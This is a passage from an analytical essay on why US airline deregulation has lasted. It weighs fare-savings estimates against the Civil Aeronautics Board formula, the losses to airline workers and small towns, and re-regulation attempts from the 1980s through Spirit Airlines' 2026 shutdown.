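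By Bailey's figures, the four largest airlines had 51.5 percent of domestic traffic in 1977 and 67.7 percent in January 1992. But individual routes became less concentrated. Under regulation, 70 percent of passengers flew on routes where one airline had at least half the traffic, and by 1992 fewer than 50 percent did.

In the next round of mergers, Delta bought Northwest in 2008, United and Continental combined in 2010, Southwest bought AirTran in 2011, and American merged with US Airways in 2013. The Justice Department sued to stop the American merger, warning that four airlines would control more than 80 percent of the domestic market, but settled after the two airlines agreed to give up slots and gates. Borman had warned in 1977 that all but a few large airlines might disappear, and his own airline, Eastern, was among those that did.

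The American Prospect (1992) argued that regulation had hidden the advantages of size. World Airways, whose low-fare applications the Board had stalled for years, could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for as much as 20 percent less than American or United. It still lost, because its rivals had national networks and could limit their fare cuts to routes where they faced a new competitor. The large airlines may have come to accept the 1978 Act partly because they found they could win under it.

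Protection from competition doesn't seem to explain why the large airlines defend the Act. Hubs and loyalty programs make entry difficult, but a law that closed routes to newcomers would protect them better. Mancur Olson argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones, which implies that four airlines should find it easier to ask for such a law than eleven did. Capture theory also implies that the industry should have tried to get regulation back, and Levine examined why it didn't in *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?* (2006).

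The most likely reason it hasn't is fare control. Airlines would presumably like closed routes and free fares, but Congress is unlikely to offer both. According to Borenstein and Rose, lawmakers in the 1930s considered power over fares essential because closed routes might otherwise lead to monopoly prices. An airline that dominates a hub already has some protection from newcomers and can charge what it likes, so it would be giving up a good deal for more protection. Southwest's costs and network also differ from those of the other three, which would make a joint request harder.

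### Then and now

The airlines' trade association changed what it told Congress. In 1975 it warned that loosening regulation would endanger the finances of the nation's airports. Its president, Paul Ignatius, told a House committee in 1976 not to trade "proven concepts" for "untested theories." The association listed routes that airlines might abandon, but GAO found that many of the trunk routes the association called unprofitable appeared to make money.

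By 2025 the association was citing low fares to defend the industry. Pinkerton (2025), in *Examining Competition in America's Skies*, told senators that airfares had fallen 1.5 percent from 2019 to 2024 while consumer prices had risen 23 percent. Relative to other prices, fares fell about 20 percent. She called outdated air traffic control the biggest threat to competition. But she was speaking at a hearing on airline competition, and an industry dominated by four companies had a strong reason to say that competition was working.

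Lawsuits may be better evidence because they cost more than testimony. Airlines have used the Act's ban on state regulation in three Supreme Court cases:

- In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), state attorneys general had tried to apply their consumer protection laws to airline advertising. TWA and other airlines sued, and the Court ruled that the Act prevented states from enforcing such rules on fare advertisements.
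- In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of American's loyalty program objected to new limits on the use of miles they had already earned. The Court rejected their claims under an Illinois consumer fraud law but let them sue for breach of contract.
- In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), the airline had removed a rabbi from its loyalty program, saying he complained too often. He argued that it had violated a duty of good faith. The Court unanimously ruled that the Act barred the claim, because Minnesota law imposed that duty whether or not the parties had agreed to it.

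TWA's chairman had dismissed deregulation in 1976 as "the proposal of the theorists," and sixteen years later the airline won a broad reading of the resulting law in court. American and Northwest used the same law to protect their loyalty programs. All three clearly valued it, but even an airline that wanted its old routes and fares back would have wanted to keep states from regulating its advertising. The cases show that airlines will go to court to defend the part of the Act that limits government, but not that they would defend the part that lets in competitors.

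### Robert Crandall's dissent

Avent-Holt calls Crandall an arch opponent of deregulation in the 1970s. Crandall then adapted to it better than almost anyone. Under him, American expanded its hubs, its Sabre reservation system, its use of yield management and its loyalty program. If investments alone were enough to change people's minds, these should have changed his.

In a speech in New York in June 2008, when fuel prices were near a record, Crandall said market forces alone would not produce a satisfactory airline industry. He called for some new regulation, including stricter financial standards for new airlines. He had retired from American ten years earlier, so he may not have been speaking for the company. But his proposal would have helped the large airlines by making it harder for new ones to start, and it would have let them keep the networks they had built since 1978.

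## What travelers gained, and what workers and small towns lost

The airlines' trade association now points to low fares when it defends deregulation. In Brookings' *The Fare Skies* (1997), the economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston reported that fares fell 33 percent after inflation between 1976 and 1993. How much of this drop the 1978 Act caused is harder to determine, because nobody knows what fares the Civil Aeronautics Board would have set if it had survived. Morrison and Winston credited deregulation with at least 60 percent of the drop, which amounts to a 20 percent cut in fares.

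### Comparing fares with the Board's formula

Most estimates start from the Board's last fare formula, which set fares by distance. The Department of Transportation has kept updating the formula as airlines' costs change, so economists can calculate a "regulated" fare for any trip and compare it with what passengers paid.

*Did Passenger Fare Savings Occur After Airline Deregulation?* (Richards 2007) gives figures for routes where American was the largest airline. In the spring of 2006, its passengers paid an average of $211 for trips of 1,001 to 1,500 miles. The formula gives $255 for the same trips, so each passenger apparently saved $44, or 17 percent. About 24,000 people a day made these trips, which puts the total saving at a little over $1 million a day.

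Morrison and Winston (1986), in *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation*, estimated that deregulation gave travelers about $6 billion a year in lower fares and better service and raised airlines' earnings by $2.5 billion a year. In a 1995 book, they estimated regulated fares with the Board's formula but raised the results by up to 8.7 percent, reasoning that airlines would have been less productive under regulation and passed their higher costs on to travelers. Their Brookings article, which also adjusted the formula, found that travelers in 1996 paid 28 percent less than they would have under regulation.

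Borenstein and Rose left out the productivity adjustment and found that fares in 2011 were 26 percent below the formula. They valued this at about $31 billion for the year, including both the savings on existing trips and the benefit of extra trips that lower fares prompted. They assumed that a 1 percent cut in fares leads to 1 percent more travel, so total spending stays the same at any fare. The gain is then total spending multiplied by ln(1/0.74), which is about 0.30, so a $31 billion gain implies that travelers spent roughly $103 billion.

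### Were fares falling anyway?

Fares fell just as fast before deregulation as after it, so the trend alone does not show that the reform lowered them. According to Borenstein and Rose, the average price per mile, adjusted for inflation, fell by 2.1 percent a year from 1968 to 1978, 2.0 percent a year from 1978 to 1988, and 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2011.

Accounting for fuel prices makes deregulation's record on fares look worse. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported on a study by Paul Dempsey, a transportation law professor, who credited cheaper fuel for lower fares and argued that they would have fallen further under regulation. Figures in *Deregulation and Labor Earnings in the Airline Industry* (Card, 1996) partly support him. The real price of jet fuel nearly doubled between 1969 and 1978, then fell by about a fifth by 1989. Fares fell in both periods, but cheaper fuel contributed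 only in the second.

Changes in aircraft suggest the opposite. Before 1978, airlines were replacing their first jets with larger and more efficient ones, which cut the cost of each seat. Card notes that this progress slowed after 1978, so one might have expected fares to fall more slowly too.

The formula deals with much of this problem because it follows airlines' actual costs per seat-mile, including fuel. But Richards points out that it set a ceiling for ordinary coach tickets, and that many passengers paid less even under regulation, with night coach, children's or military fares. Average full fares were about 15 percent below the formula in 1976, before Alfred Kahn arrived at the Board. On American's trips of 1,001 to 1,500 miles, a 15 percent reduction lowers the regulated fare from $255 to about $217 and the saving from $44 to $5.

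The formula also assumes that airlines fill 55 percent of their seats, but in 2011 they filled 83 percent. Borenstein and Rose estimate that about 80 percent of an airline's costs stay the same however many passengers are on board. Spreading those costs over 51 percent more passengers would lower the formula fare by 27 percent, slightly more than the whole saving.

The table applies each change separately to the 2011 figures. The formula fare is set at 100, so the actual fare is 74.

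| Assumption about regulated fares | Regulated fare | Actual fare compared with it | Gain to travelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as it stands | 100 | 26% lower | $31 billion |
| Raised 8.7% for productivity | 108.7 | 32% lower | $40 billion |
| Cut 15% for discounts | 85 | 13% lower | $14 billion |
| Recalculated for planes 83% full | 73 | 1% higher | −$1 billion |

The discount correction seems right, since the comparison should use the fares people actually paid under regulation. The correction for full planes probably goes too far. Airlines filled their seats largely because deregulation let them sell the empty ones cheaply, so the correction leaves out much of what deregulation did. Still, a regulator might have learned to demand fuller planes, and passengers gave up some comfort for the lower fares. A saving of around 13 percent in 2011, minus something for the discomfort, is perhaps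 the most defensible figure.

It would not hold for every year. Richards found that fares on the thousand busiest city pairs, relative to the formula, were about 8 percent higher in 1998 than in 1979, but about 16 percent lower in 2005 than in 1979. He attributes much of the change to the collapse in demand after the September 2001 attacks, when airlines cut fares and lost billions of dollars. Part of the travelers' gain in those years came from the airlines' shareholders and creditors.

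Richards concludes that regulation would generally have kept fares lower, but this assumes a very strict Board. In 1977, airlines earned 5.1 percent on their investment, against the Board's standard of 12 percent. But after the Board's adjustments for wasted seats and discounts, they would have qualified for a fare increase of only about 1 percent. It's hard to believe that a Board with a history of protecting weak airlines would have stayed this strict for decades.

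### More flying, fuller planes, uneven fares

People fly much more than they did in 1978, but traffic has grown more slowly since the reform than before it. Borenstein and Rose report that passenger-miles grew by 7.6 percent a year in the decade before deregulation, 6.1 percent in the decade after, and 2.4 percent from then until 2011. Card adjusted for economic growth and still found that trend growth was about 1.8 percentage points a year slower after 1978. A maturing industry would have slowed anyway, so this doesn't show that deregulation discouraged travel.

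Passengers liked some changes in service and disliked others. The number of domestic flights nearly doubled between 1984 and 2011, and the number of routes with nonstop service grew by more than 60 percent. Passengers complained about having to change planes at hubs, but Borenstein and Rose found that, on trips of the same length, they were less likely to change planes in 2011 than in 1979. Coach seats became smaller, and the empty middle seat became rare. When flights were full, a passenger who missed a connection might also wait much longer for another seat.

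Smaller aircraft account for some of the crowding. Richards reports that between 1983 and 2004 the average plane shrank from 163 seats to 142, while the share of seats filled rose from 59.6 to 74.4 percent. If each plane had carried the same number of people as before, that share would have risen only to about 68 percent.

The gains were also uneven, because airlines stopped charging long-distance travelers extra to keep short trips cheap. In 1979, average fares on trips of up to 250 miles were 2 percent below the formula, but by 2005 they were 33 percent above it. On trips of more than 2,000 miles, average fares went from 27 percent below the formula to 46 percent below it. According to Borenstein and Rose, differences in average fares between routes of similar length also nearly doubled from 1979 to 1996.

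Two people on the same plane could also pay very different amounts. By 2001, the standard deviation of a typical airline's fares on a single route was nearly three-quarters of the average fare, more than double the 1979 figure. In 2011, the average fare was 26 percent below the formula fare, but nearly a third of economy passengers paid more than the formula fare for their trip.

### Travelers as a political force

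The gain in 2011 came to about $100 for each American at the higher figure of $31 billion, and less than $50 at $14 billion. Stakes that small rarely produce an effective lobby, but Patashnik and Zelizer list airline deregulation, along with the Clean Air Act, among the reforms that lasted.

The largest savings went to vacationers, who might fly once a year and had little reason to follow aviation policy. Frequent business travelers knew the industry best and were better placed to lead a passengers' lobby, but they were also the most likely to pay the high fares, and their employers usually bought the tickets.

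Many travelers did not think they had gained anything. In a 1992 essay in The American Prospect, a lawyer who had come to Washington with Kahn in the late 1970s called the remaining defenders of deregulation "a lonely lot." He wrote that a "silent majority" might appreciate being able to fly more, but that complaints about high fares and bad service were louder. He had invested in an airline that failed, which may have made him more pessimistic, though he still considered the growth in service a long-term success.

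Their dissatisfaction is understandable. A passenger could compare a fare with last year's, or with what the person in the next seat had paid, but not with the fare the Board would have set in 1992. The same essay cites a one-way ticket from Washington to Detroit for $310. Someone who bought it would have known that others paid far less, and would have had little reason to thank Congress.

Travelers could still have protected the law without organizing or even liking it. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators try to anticipate what inattentive voters would think if a journalist or an opponent at the next election drew their attention to an issue. Arnold held that voters will punish a legislator only if they can trace a harm to him. They have to notice the harm, see that a government decision caused it, and know how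 the legislator voted.

A law restoring fare control could easily meet these conditions. If it raised the average fare from 74 to 85 on the scale in the table, tickets would cost about 15 percent more. Passengers would see the increase the next time they booked a flight, and an opponent could point to a legislator's recorded vote. A legislator who left deregulation alone would be much harder to blame for a high fare, since passengers would be more likely to blame the airline.

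This is difficult to test, because if Arnold is right, legislators avoid the votes that would rouse people. Rules that raise fares less visibly offer some evidence. Brookings estimated that limits on takeoffs and landings added $17 to $22 to one-way fares in 1996 on routes involving O'Hare, LaGuardia or Washington National. The limits dated from the late 1960s and had survived deregulation. Congress also left the Wright Amendment in place for decades, although it kept low fares off many routes from Dallas. Few passengers could have known that either rule cost them money, so Arnold's theory would predict little pressure to repeal them. But both rules also had organized defenders among the airlines and airports that benefited, which could explain their survival just as well.

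The repeal of the 1988 Medicare drug law is clearer evidence that Congress responds when voters notice a cost. But older Americans are unusually active in politics, so travelers are not a comparable group. Polls quoted in The American Prospect found that 19 percent of Americans took pleasure trips by air in 1977 and 25 percent in 1988. By then, more voters would have noticed higher fares, but three-quarters of the public still took no such trips.

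Even if Arnold is right, travelers wouldn't necessarily defend deregulation. A politician could have turned them against it by promising to end confusing fares and cramped planes. Travelers made it risky for Congress to raise fares, but they could do so without supporting the free entry and pricing that had lowered them.

### Airline workers

Pilots and flight attendants could tell much more easily whether they had lost. Their employers asked for pay cuts within a few years of the Act, and many of the new airlines hired nonunion crews. Some profitable airlines kept existing staff at the old rates but put new hires on lower pay scales.

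Card compared the 1980 and 1990 censuses and found that airline workers' earnings had fallen by about 10 percent relative to those of other workers. Pilots, flight attendants, managers and secretaries all lost roughly the same percentage, which suggests that regulation had raised pay throughout the airlines, including for people who did not fly. But mechanics' relative pay hardly changed.

Airline employment grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1978 to 1994, compared with only 0.5 percent a year in the decade before deregulation, even without counting Federal Express, which joined the official figures in 1986. But the new jobs were little help to a pilot whose airline had closed, especially if he had to start again at the bottom of another airline's seniority list.

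Card also used six government surveys, taken between 1984 and 1994, of people who had lost their jobs. Former airline workers had lost about as much pay as people who lost jobs in other industries, and those who left the industry did as well as those who found another airline job. He concluded that regulation had given airline workers only a modest pay premium. But his evidence ends before the bankruptcies of the 2000s, when several large airlines cut labor costs again.

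### The promise to displaced employees

Congress had expected some of these losses. Section 43 of the 1978 Act promised longtime employees who lost their jobs monthly payments and a right to be hired first at other airlines. Judge Stephen Williams later wrote, in an appeals court opinion on the program, that Congress wanted to reduce the harm to these workers.

To qualify for payments, an employee needed at least four years at a regulated airline when the Act passed. The employee also had to lose work or pay because the airline had gone bankrupt or cut at least 7.5 percent of its full-time staff within a year, and the Board had to find that deregulation was the major cause. In *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock*, Gesell (1986), a federal judge in Washington, found that Congress had never funded the payments and that the government had never paid anyone.

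The right to be hired did not need federal money. Employees with four years' service who lost their jobs within ten years of the Act, other than for cause, were supposed to have first claim on openings in their occupation. The Senate bill had required them to prove that deregulation was responsible, but Congress dropped that condition after airline representatives testified that there was no way to tell which job losses deregulation had caused. Gesell remarked that Congress had apparently been "more generous with the airlines' money than with the public's."

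The Labor Department proposed rules in 1979 but did not issue final ones until 1983. A court struck them down the day they took effect, because the law gave Congress an unconstitutional veto over them. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1985, and the department issued the rules again that December. Fifteen airlines sued, arguing among other things that the rules endangered safety. Judge Gesell rejected nearly all of their objections in January 1986, but by then more than seven of the program's ten years had passed.

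Even if the rules had taken effect in 1979, they would not have covered many of the new jobs. The duty to hire applied only to airlines that had held Board certificates before deregulation. People Express and the other new airlines were exempt, and they were hiring while many of the older airlines were laying people off.

The pilots' union and the Teamsters kept trying, and brought a case over the payments in which Judge Abner Mikva wrote an appeals court opinion. But Congress repealed the program in 1998, and the Department of Labor (2006) removed the rules eight years later. These unions had organized members with much more at stake than any passenger, which by Mancur Olson's reasoning should have helped them. They may have failed because they had to persuade Congress to spend money, while their opponents only needed it to do nothing.

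### Small towns and the Essential Air Service

Small towns did better on average than their representatives had feared. In 1990, GAO reported on fares at 112 airports. Between 1979 and 1988, the average fare per mile, after inflation, dropped about 5 percent in large communities but more than 9 percent in small and medium-sized ones. It fell at 38 of the 49 small-community airports.

By a different measure, the advantage did not last. Brookings compared 1996 fares with those the Board's formula would have set and found savings of 29 percent on trips involving the largest airports, 17 percent at small ones, and very little at the smallest. About 90 percent of the difference came from emptier and smaller planes, which cost more per passenger, and about 10 percent came from weaker competition. The number of flights rose slightly even at the smallest airports.

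These averages did little to reassure towns that might lose their only airline. The 1978 Act replaced the Board's cross-subsidies with the Essential Air Service, which pays airlines directly to keep flying to small communities. The program was initially meant to ensure at least two flights a day for about 150 of them.

Congress extended the original ten-year guarantee for another ten years in 1987 and removed the time limit in 1996. By the mid-2020s the subsidy cost roughly half a billion dollars a year. By most estimates, that is a small fraction of what travelers gain from deregulation, but the subsidy per passenger can be large. In Ely, Nevada, it was more than $3,000 in 2011.

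That summer, House Republicans tried to end the subsidy at thirteen airports, including Ely's, as part of a bill to keep the Federal Aviation Administration running. Senate Democrats, led by Harry Reid of Nevada, refused to pass it. The agency partly shut down for two weeks and sent about 4,000 employees home without pay. The Senate then accepted the bill, on the understanding that the transportation secretary could waive the cuts. The program also has Republican defenders, including Senators Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Susan Collins of Maine. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed ending the program's annual appropriation, but Congress kept funding it.

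The same law created the Essential Air Service and the employee program, and both were supposed to last about ten years. But every subsidized airport has two senators and a representative, and the whole town notices if its last flight stops. Arnold's theory would lead us to expect Congress to protect the air service. Displaced workers, by contrast, lived all over the country, and the government had trouble deciding whether they had lost their jobs because of deregulation. The subsidy also started immediately, so towns and airlines had something to defend while the workers were still waiting for their first payment.

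The subsidy probably helped deregulation survive by giving senators from rural states less reason to attack it. But its recipients do not necessarily support open competition. An airline that flies mainly subsidized routes depends on the payments, and so do the towns it serves. Both could support a return to route control if the payments continued or the new rules guaranteed the flights in some other way.

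## Attempts to bring regulation back, and why they failed

Senators from rural states were among the first to regret the 1978 Act. In 1985 Jim Sasser of Tennessee said Congress no longer saw it favorably, because members had watched air service to their states decline. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate's Democrats until 1989, apologized for voting for it: "I admit my error; I confess my unwisdom." *Written Testimony of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2025) quotes both men. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wants to regulate airlines more heavily, so he had reason to pick senators who agreed with him. But Byrd was one of the most powerful senators, and Congress still did not restore control of fares or routes.

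Many later proposals would not have restored government control of fares and routes either. Re-regulation would mean the government again setting fares or telling airlines which cities to serve, decisions the 1978 Act gave to the airlines. Most of the airline rules adopted since then deal with disclosure, refunds and the treatment of passengers. For example, an airline that must show its bag fee before a customer pays can still charge what it likes.

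### Delays and takeovers in the 1980s

In 1987, after a bad year for delays, both houses of Congress passed bills to make airlines report late flights and lost bags, but they never agreed on a final version. The Department of Transportation met part of the demand by requiring the large airlines to publish how often their flights arrived on time.

Two years later, investors bought Northwest largely with borrowed money, and others bid for United. The House passed a bill that would have let the secretary of transportation block such takeovers. President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed it, and it did not become law. The bill would have given the government a say in who owned an airline, but not in where the airline flew or what it charged.

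### The 1993 commission

Supporters of regulation had a better opportunity in the early 1990s, when airlines reported losses of about $10 billion in three years and Congress created a National Commission to Ensure a Strong and Competitive Airline Industry. Kahn reviewed the commission's report in *Change, Challenge and Competition*, written for the magazine *Regulation*. He thought the commission's instructions had largely ruled out any serious discussion of returning to the system of 1938, because Congress kept asking for an industry that was competitive as well as strong.

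The fourteen voting members included union leaders, bankers, professors and former officials. Only two were airline executives, the head of Southwest and an official of Federal Express. Both companies owed most of their growth to deregulation, while American, United and Delta had no vote.

Most of the recommendations concerned air traffic control, taxes and foreign investment, but the commission also wanted the president to appoint a committee to review airlines' finances, which alarmed Kahn. The committee would warn the secretary of transportation when an airline's condition posed a risk to the public or the industry. The secretary could already take away the license of an airline that was unfit to operate, and Kahn feared that the two powers together would bring back the old system. The committee might decide that an airline's plan to expand or cut fares would hurt the industry, and the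 secretary could then threaten its license if it went ahead. The Civil Aeronautics Board had refused new routes for much the same reason.

John Robson, Kahn's predecessor at the Board, sat on the commission and dissented from this proposal, calling it "a possible Trojan Horse for airline reregulation." John Peterpaul of the machinists' union dissented from the other side, complaining that the commission had avoided asking whether an airline industry could be both strong and competitive.

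Kahn thought this was a fair question, and he conceded that airlines had proved more prone to destructive competition than he and other reformers had predicted. But he blamed much of the losses on debt. Mergers and takeovers had added about $2 billion a year to the industry's interest payments, which would account for about 60 percent of the losses from 1990 to 1992. He saw no reason to protect investors from their own mistakes by raising fares.

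In October 1995 President Clinton said his transportation secretary had carried out the vast majority of the commission's recommendations and that airlines were making money again. Chris Sununu, who heads Airlines for America, quotes the speech in *The 30,000 Foot View* (2026). The government did not take back control of fares or routes, and the unions had a weaker case for it once profits returned.

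### The 1998 guidelines on predatory pricing

Predatory pricing means cutting prices to drive out a competitor, in order to raise them later. Suppose a newcomer starts flying a large airline's route. The large airline could match its fares on a few seats and still earn $80,000 a day. Instead it adds flights, sells most of its seats at the low fare and earns $50,000. Giving up $30,000 a day probably makes sense only if the large airline expects the newcomer to leave.

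In April 1998 the Department of Transportation proposed guidelines that would treat this kind of response as an unfair method of competition, using a power it had inherited from the Board. Small airlines wanted the guidelines. Spirit complained that Northwest had driven it off routes from Detroit in 1996 with low fares and extra flights. The large airlines argued that the guidelines would bring back fare regulation and make airlines afraid to offer discounts. The department dropped the guidelines in January 2001. The Justice Department separately sued American over similar conduct in Dallas, and lost.

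The guidelines would have interfered with fares to keep routes open to newcomers. The airlines most dependent on deregulation still supported the guidelines, because they needed access to routes more than they needed their rivals to be completely free to set prices.

### Aid with conditions

Eleven days after the September 2001 attacks, Congress enacted a law offering airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law let the secretary of transportation require airlines that took the cash to keep serving the places they served before the attacks. Another law that autumn required airlines to honor a failed competitor's tickets "to the extent practicable." That duty expired in 2005, according to Travelers United's *Spirit Airlines death shows why we need better passenger protections*.

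The pandemic aid of 2020 came with a similar condition, and this time the department enforced it. For about six months, airlines had to keep a minimum number of flights to most of the US cities they already served, and they needed an exemption to drop a city. This was probably the closest the country has come to regulating routes since 1981. The airlines accepted the rule because they needed the money, and it ended on schedule.

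### From the mergers of 2008 to Sitaraman's proposals

High fuel prices and a new round of mergers revived the argument in 2008. Robert Crandall called for new regulation that year. James Oberstar, who chaired the House transportation committee, opposed the mergers and warned that they might lead Congress to regulate fares again. But antitrust officials let the mergers go ahead, and Oberstar lost his seat in 2010. In 2012 Phillip Longman and Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued in the Washington Monthly that deregulation was ruining cities such as Memphis and St. Louis.

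The government adopted consumer rules in these years instead. A 2011 rule required airlines to advertise the full ticket price, including taxes. Spirit and other airlines challenged it in court and lost in 2012, according to The National Law Review's *DOT Proposes to Revamp its Air Fare Advertising Rules* (2026).

Sitaraman has since made the fullest case for treating airlines as a public utility. Larger airline networks attract more passengers, so he thinks the industry tends toward a few dominant firms and needs rules like those for railroads or electricity. Buck and Sitaraman discuss four options in *Why Flying is Miserable and Why It Doesn't Have to Be*, an interview about Sitaraman's 2023 book: nationalizing the airlines, regulating a single monopoly, creating a public airline, and "regulated competition." Sitaraman expected only regulated competition to be feasible.

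Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Hearing Looks at Antitrust Issues in Airline Sector* describes two versions of it that he gave senators in September 2025. One would cap any airline's share of traffic at a large airport at, for example, 30 percent. Delta has 74 percent in Atlanta, so if total traffic stayed the same, it would have to give up about three-fifths of its business at its main hub. A hub loses connections faster than it loses routes, so Delta would fight the cap much harder than a law that froze everyone's routes.

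The other proposal is modeled on the drafts sports leagues use to assign new players. The four largest airlines would take turns choosing from a list of cities with little or no service until every city had an airline. Each airline would have to provide a minimum number of flights to its cities, with fares capped according to distance. This would restore control of routes and fares for those cities, though other airlines could still fly there. It might also let Congress end the Essential Air Service subsidies. The large airlines would then pay for these flights out of profits from other routes, much as they did under the Board.

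At the same hearing, the heads of Frontier and Allegiant asked Congress to open more airport gates. They supported a bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren that would require airports that used federal grants to build terminals to keep at least a quarter of their gates for common use and reserve no more than half for any one airline. Both airlines wanted the government to restrain their larger rivals, but they did not ask it to control routes.

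### The fee and refund rules of 2024

In April 2024 the Biden administration issued two consumer rules. One required airlines to show bag and change fees along with the fare. The other required them to refund passengers automatically after a cancellation or a long delay.

Airlines sued over the fee rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down. Mondaq's *A Busy Week For Aviation Regulatory Developments* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation restored the 2011 disclosure rules in July 2026, and calls this a major victory for the industry. On the same day, the department proposed letting airlines display taxes and fees as prominently as the total price, and it was also considering repealing the full-price rule.

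The refund rule did better, though it nearly failed too. Schwenk and Brewster reported in *Congress Is Trying to Stop Automatic Flight Refunds* that within days of the rule, four lawmakers who oversaw aviation were advancing a bill that might have required passengers to apply for refunds. After public criticism, Congress wrote automatic refunds into that year's aviation law, so a later administration could not withdraw the requirement without Congress.

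The second Trump administration has generally sided with the airlines. It withdrew a plan to make them pay cash compensation for delays they caused and waived an $11 million fine on Southwest (Shepardson, 2026, *Congress to hold hearing on US airline competition, regulation*). Democrats responded in December 2025 with a bill that would make airlines pay for passengers' hotels and meals (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025).

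Airlines do not oppose every new rule. In June 2026 Sununu told a House panel that his association would support a ban on surveillance pricing, the use of a customer's personal data to help set the price. Maharishi (2026), in *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, noted that the association also insists no airline does this, so a ban should cost its members little. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House commerce committee, was less sure, and in August he asked eight airlines how they set their fares, according to The Link News' *Pallone Presses U.S. Airlines for Answers on Surveillance Pricing* (2026).

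### The end of Spirit Airlines

Spirit had long been highly profitable but had not made a profit since 2019. In July 2022 JetBlue agreed to buy it for $3.8 billion, beating an offer from Frontier. The Justice Department sued, and in January 2024 Judge William Young blocked the deal because it would reduce competition, addressing his ruling to Spirit's "dedicated customers."

Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November. It turned down another offer from Frontier in early 2025 and filed for bankruptcy again in August. The two airlines reopened talks in December but did not reach a deal. Reason reports that weeks before the war in Iran began in February 2026, at least two large airlines expected Spirit to close within days. Spirit kept flying, but between February and May the price of jet fuel rose from $2.12 to $4.16 a gallon.

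President Trump then proposed a rescue in which the government would lend Spirit $500 million and receive 90 percent of the company, according to Brownell (2026) in *Joe Biden And Donald Trump Crushed Spirit Airlines In Rare Bipartisan Effort*. Some of Trump's closest advisers and many Republicans in Congress opposed the plan. In late April, a source told Isidore that two of Spirit's three groups of creditors had agreed to it. But the creditors as a whole rejected it, and Spirit stopped flying at 3 a.m. on 2 May. Reuters put the loss at about 15,000 jobs, including contractors, while other reports put it at 17,000.

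Fares on Spirit's routes now seemed likely to rise. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had no power to cap them, so he asked the airlines to limit them voluntarily. Within a day, the Republican administration had obtained temporary limits without a law or an agency to set them. United, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest agreed to sell stranded Spirit customers one-way tickets for about $200, according to Fox Business' *Trump Transportation Secretary Duffy announces relief for Spirit Airlines flyers, employees* (2026). JetBlue and Southwest kept the offer open for 72 hours, Delta for five days and United for two weeks. American and Delta cut fares on busy routes that Spirit had served, and Allegiant froze its prices where the two had competed, according to Financial Express' *US moves to support 17,000 Spirit Airlines employees with hiring boost*.

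### Who killed Spirit?

A House antitrust panel took up this question on 24 June 2026 and split along party lines, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Aviation Antitrust* (2026). Republicans blamed the Biden administration for blocking the merger of Spirit and JetBlue. Jim Jordan, who chairs the full Judiciary Committee, argued that the combined airline would have had only about 10 percent of the market and could have competed better with the four largest airlines. He accepted that fares might have risen a little, but thought this far better than losing Spirit altogether.

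Democrats blamed the war and the price of fuel. Becca Balint, the panel's senior Democrat, said the merger would have raised fares on Spirit's routes by as much as 40 percent. Nancy Rose, an economist and former senior antitrust official, testified that blocking the merger had kept Spirit's low fares available for two more years. She thought, however, that a merger between Spirit and Frontier might have increased competition.

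Neither party's explanation seems sufficient. Spirit was in serious trouble before fuel prices rose, and large airlines paid the same prices and survived. But JetBlue had been losing money every year too, and it would have taken on Spirit's planes and costs just before the fuel shock. The merger might have saved many of Spirit's jobs, but it would also have ended Spirit as a separate low-fare airline, which passengers lost in May anyway.

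Sitaraman (2026) blamed the system as a whole, arguing in *How to Think About Spirit’s Failure—and the Airline Crisis* that if airlines can survive only through mergers and bailouts, the industry is more like a public utility than a competitive market. At the hearing, however, the debate was mostly about how to increase competition. Members of both parties were interested in changing the rules on airport slots and gates. Republicans praised the 1978 Act, while Balint wanted the consumer protections back.

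No bill to restore general control of fares or routes appears to have followed by late 2026. Congress's work on aviation focused mainly on safety after a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The possibility of a much larger airline did not change the debate. In April, Bloomberg reported that United's chief executive had suggested to Trump that United merge with American. Four House Democrats threatened that a future administration would break up the merged company (Common Dreams, *Anti-Monopoly Dems Say Proposed Airline Megamerger 'Should Never See Light of Day'*), but they did not threaten to regulate its fares.

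### Testing the explanations

There are at least five plausible reasons why re-regulation has not happened, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Who testifies | Which bills move | When low-cost carriers weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defenders | Airlines that grew under the 1978 Act defend it | Only those these airlines can accept | Re-regulation gains support |
| No agency | No officials ask for their old powers back | Few; changes come through the department's remaining powers | Little changes |
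| Any law is hard to pass | Many people ask for re-regulation | Bills start well and then stall | Little changes |
| Good results | Complaints come from places with bad service | Bills follow losses, delays or high fares | Re-regulation gains support if fares rise |
| Belief in markets | Critics ask for more competition | Antitrust, disclosure and access to airports | Politicians look for new competitors |

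Low-cost carriers were weak both around 1990 and in 2026, and Congress did not bring back regulation either time. In the early 1990s, the large airlines were also losing money, and a minority on a national commission favored re-regulation. In 2026, the large airlines were mostly profitable, and the idea hardly came up. Support for regulation seems to depend more on the finances of the whole industry than on those of its newest airlines.

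The new firms are also still part of the debate. Airlines for America's members include Southwest, JetBlue, FedEx and UPS, alongside American, Delta and United. Sununu's testimony includes a section on the benefits of cargo deregulation, which let FedEx use large aircraft. FedEx may be the richest company that could not have grown as it did under the old rules. But a law that controlled only passenger fares would do it little harm, so it might not spend much to stop one.

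Because the Board had closed, people who wanted new rules tried to add them through the Department of Transportation. The 1998 guidelines and the 2024 fee rule both relied on powers the department had kept, and neither lasted. Kahn and Robson worried that the 1993 committee would give the department something like the Board's old role. But the Board's closing doesn't explain why Congress never tried to create a new agency.

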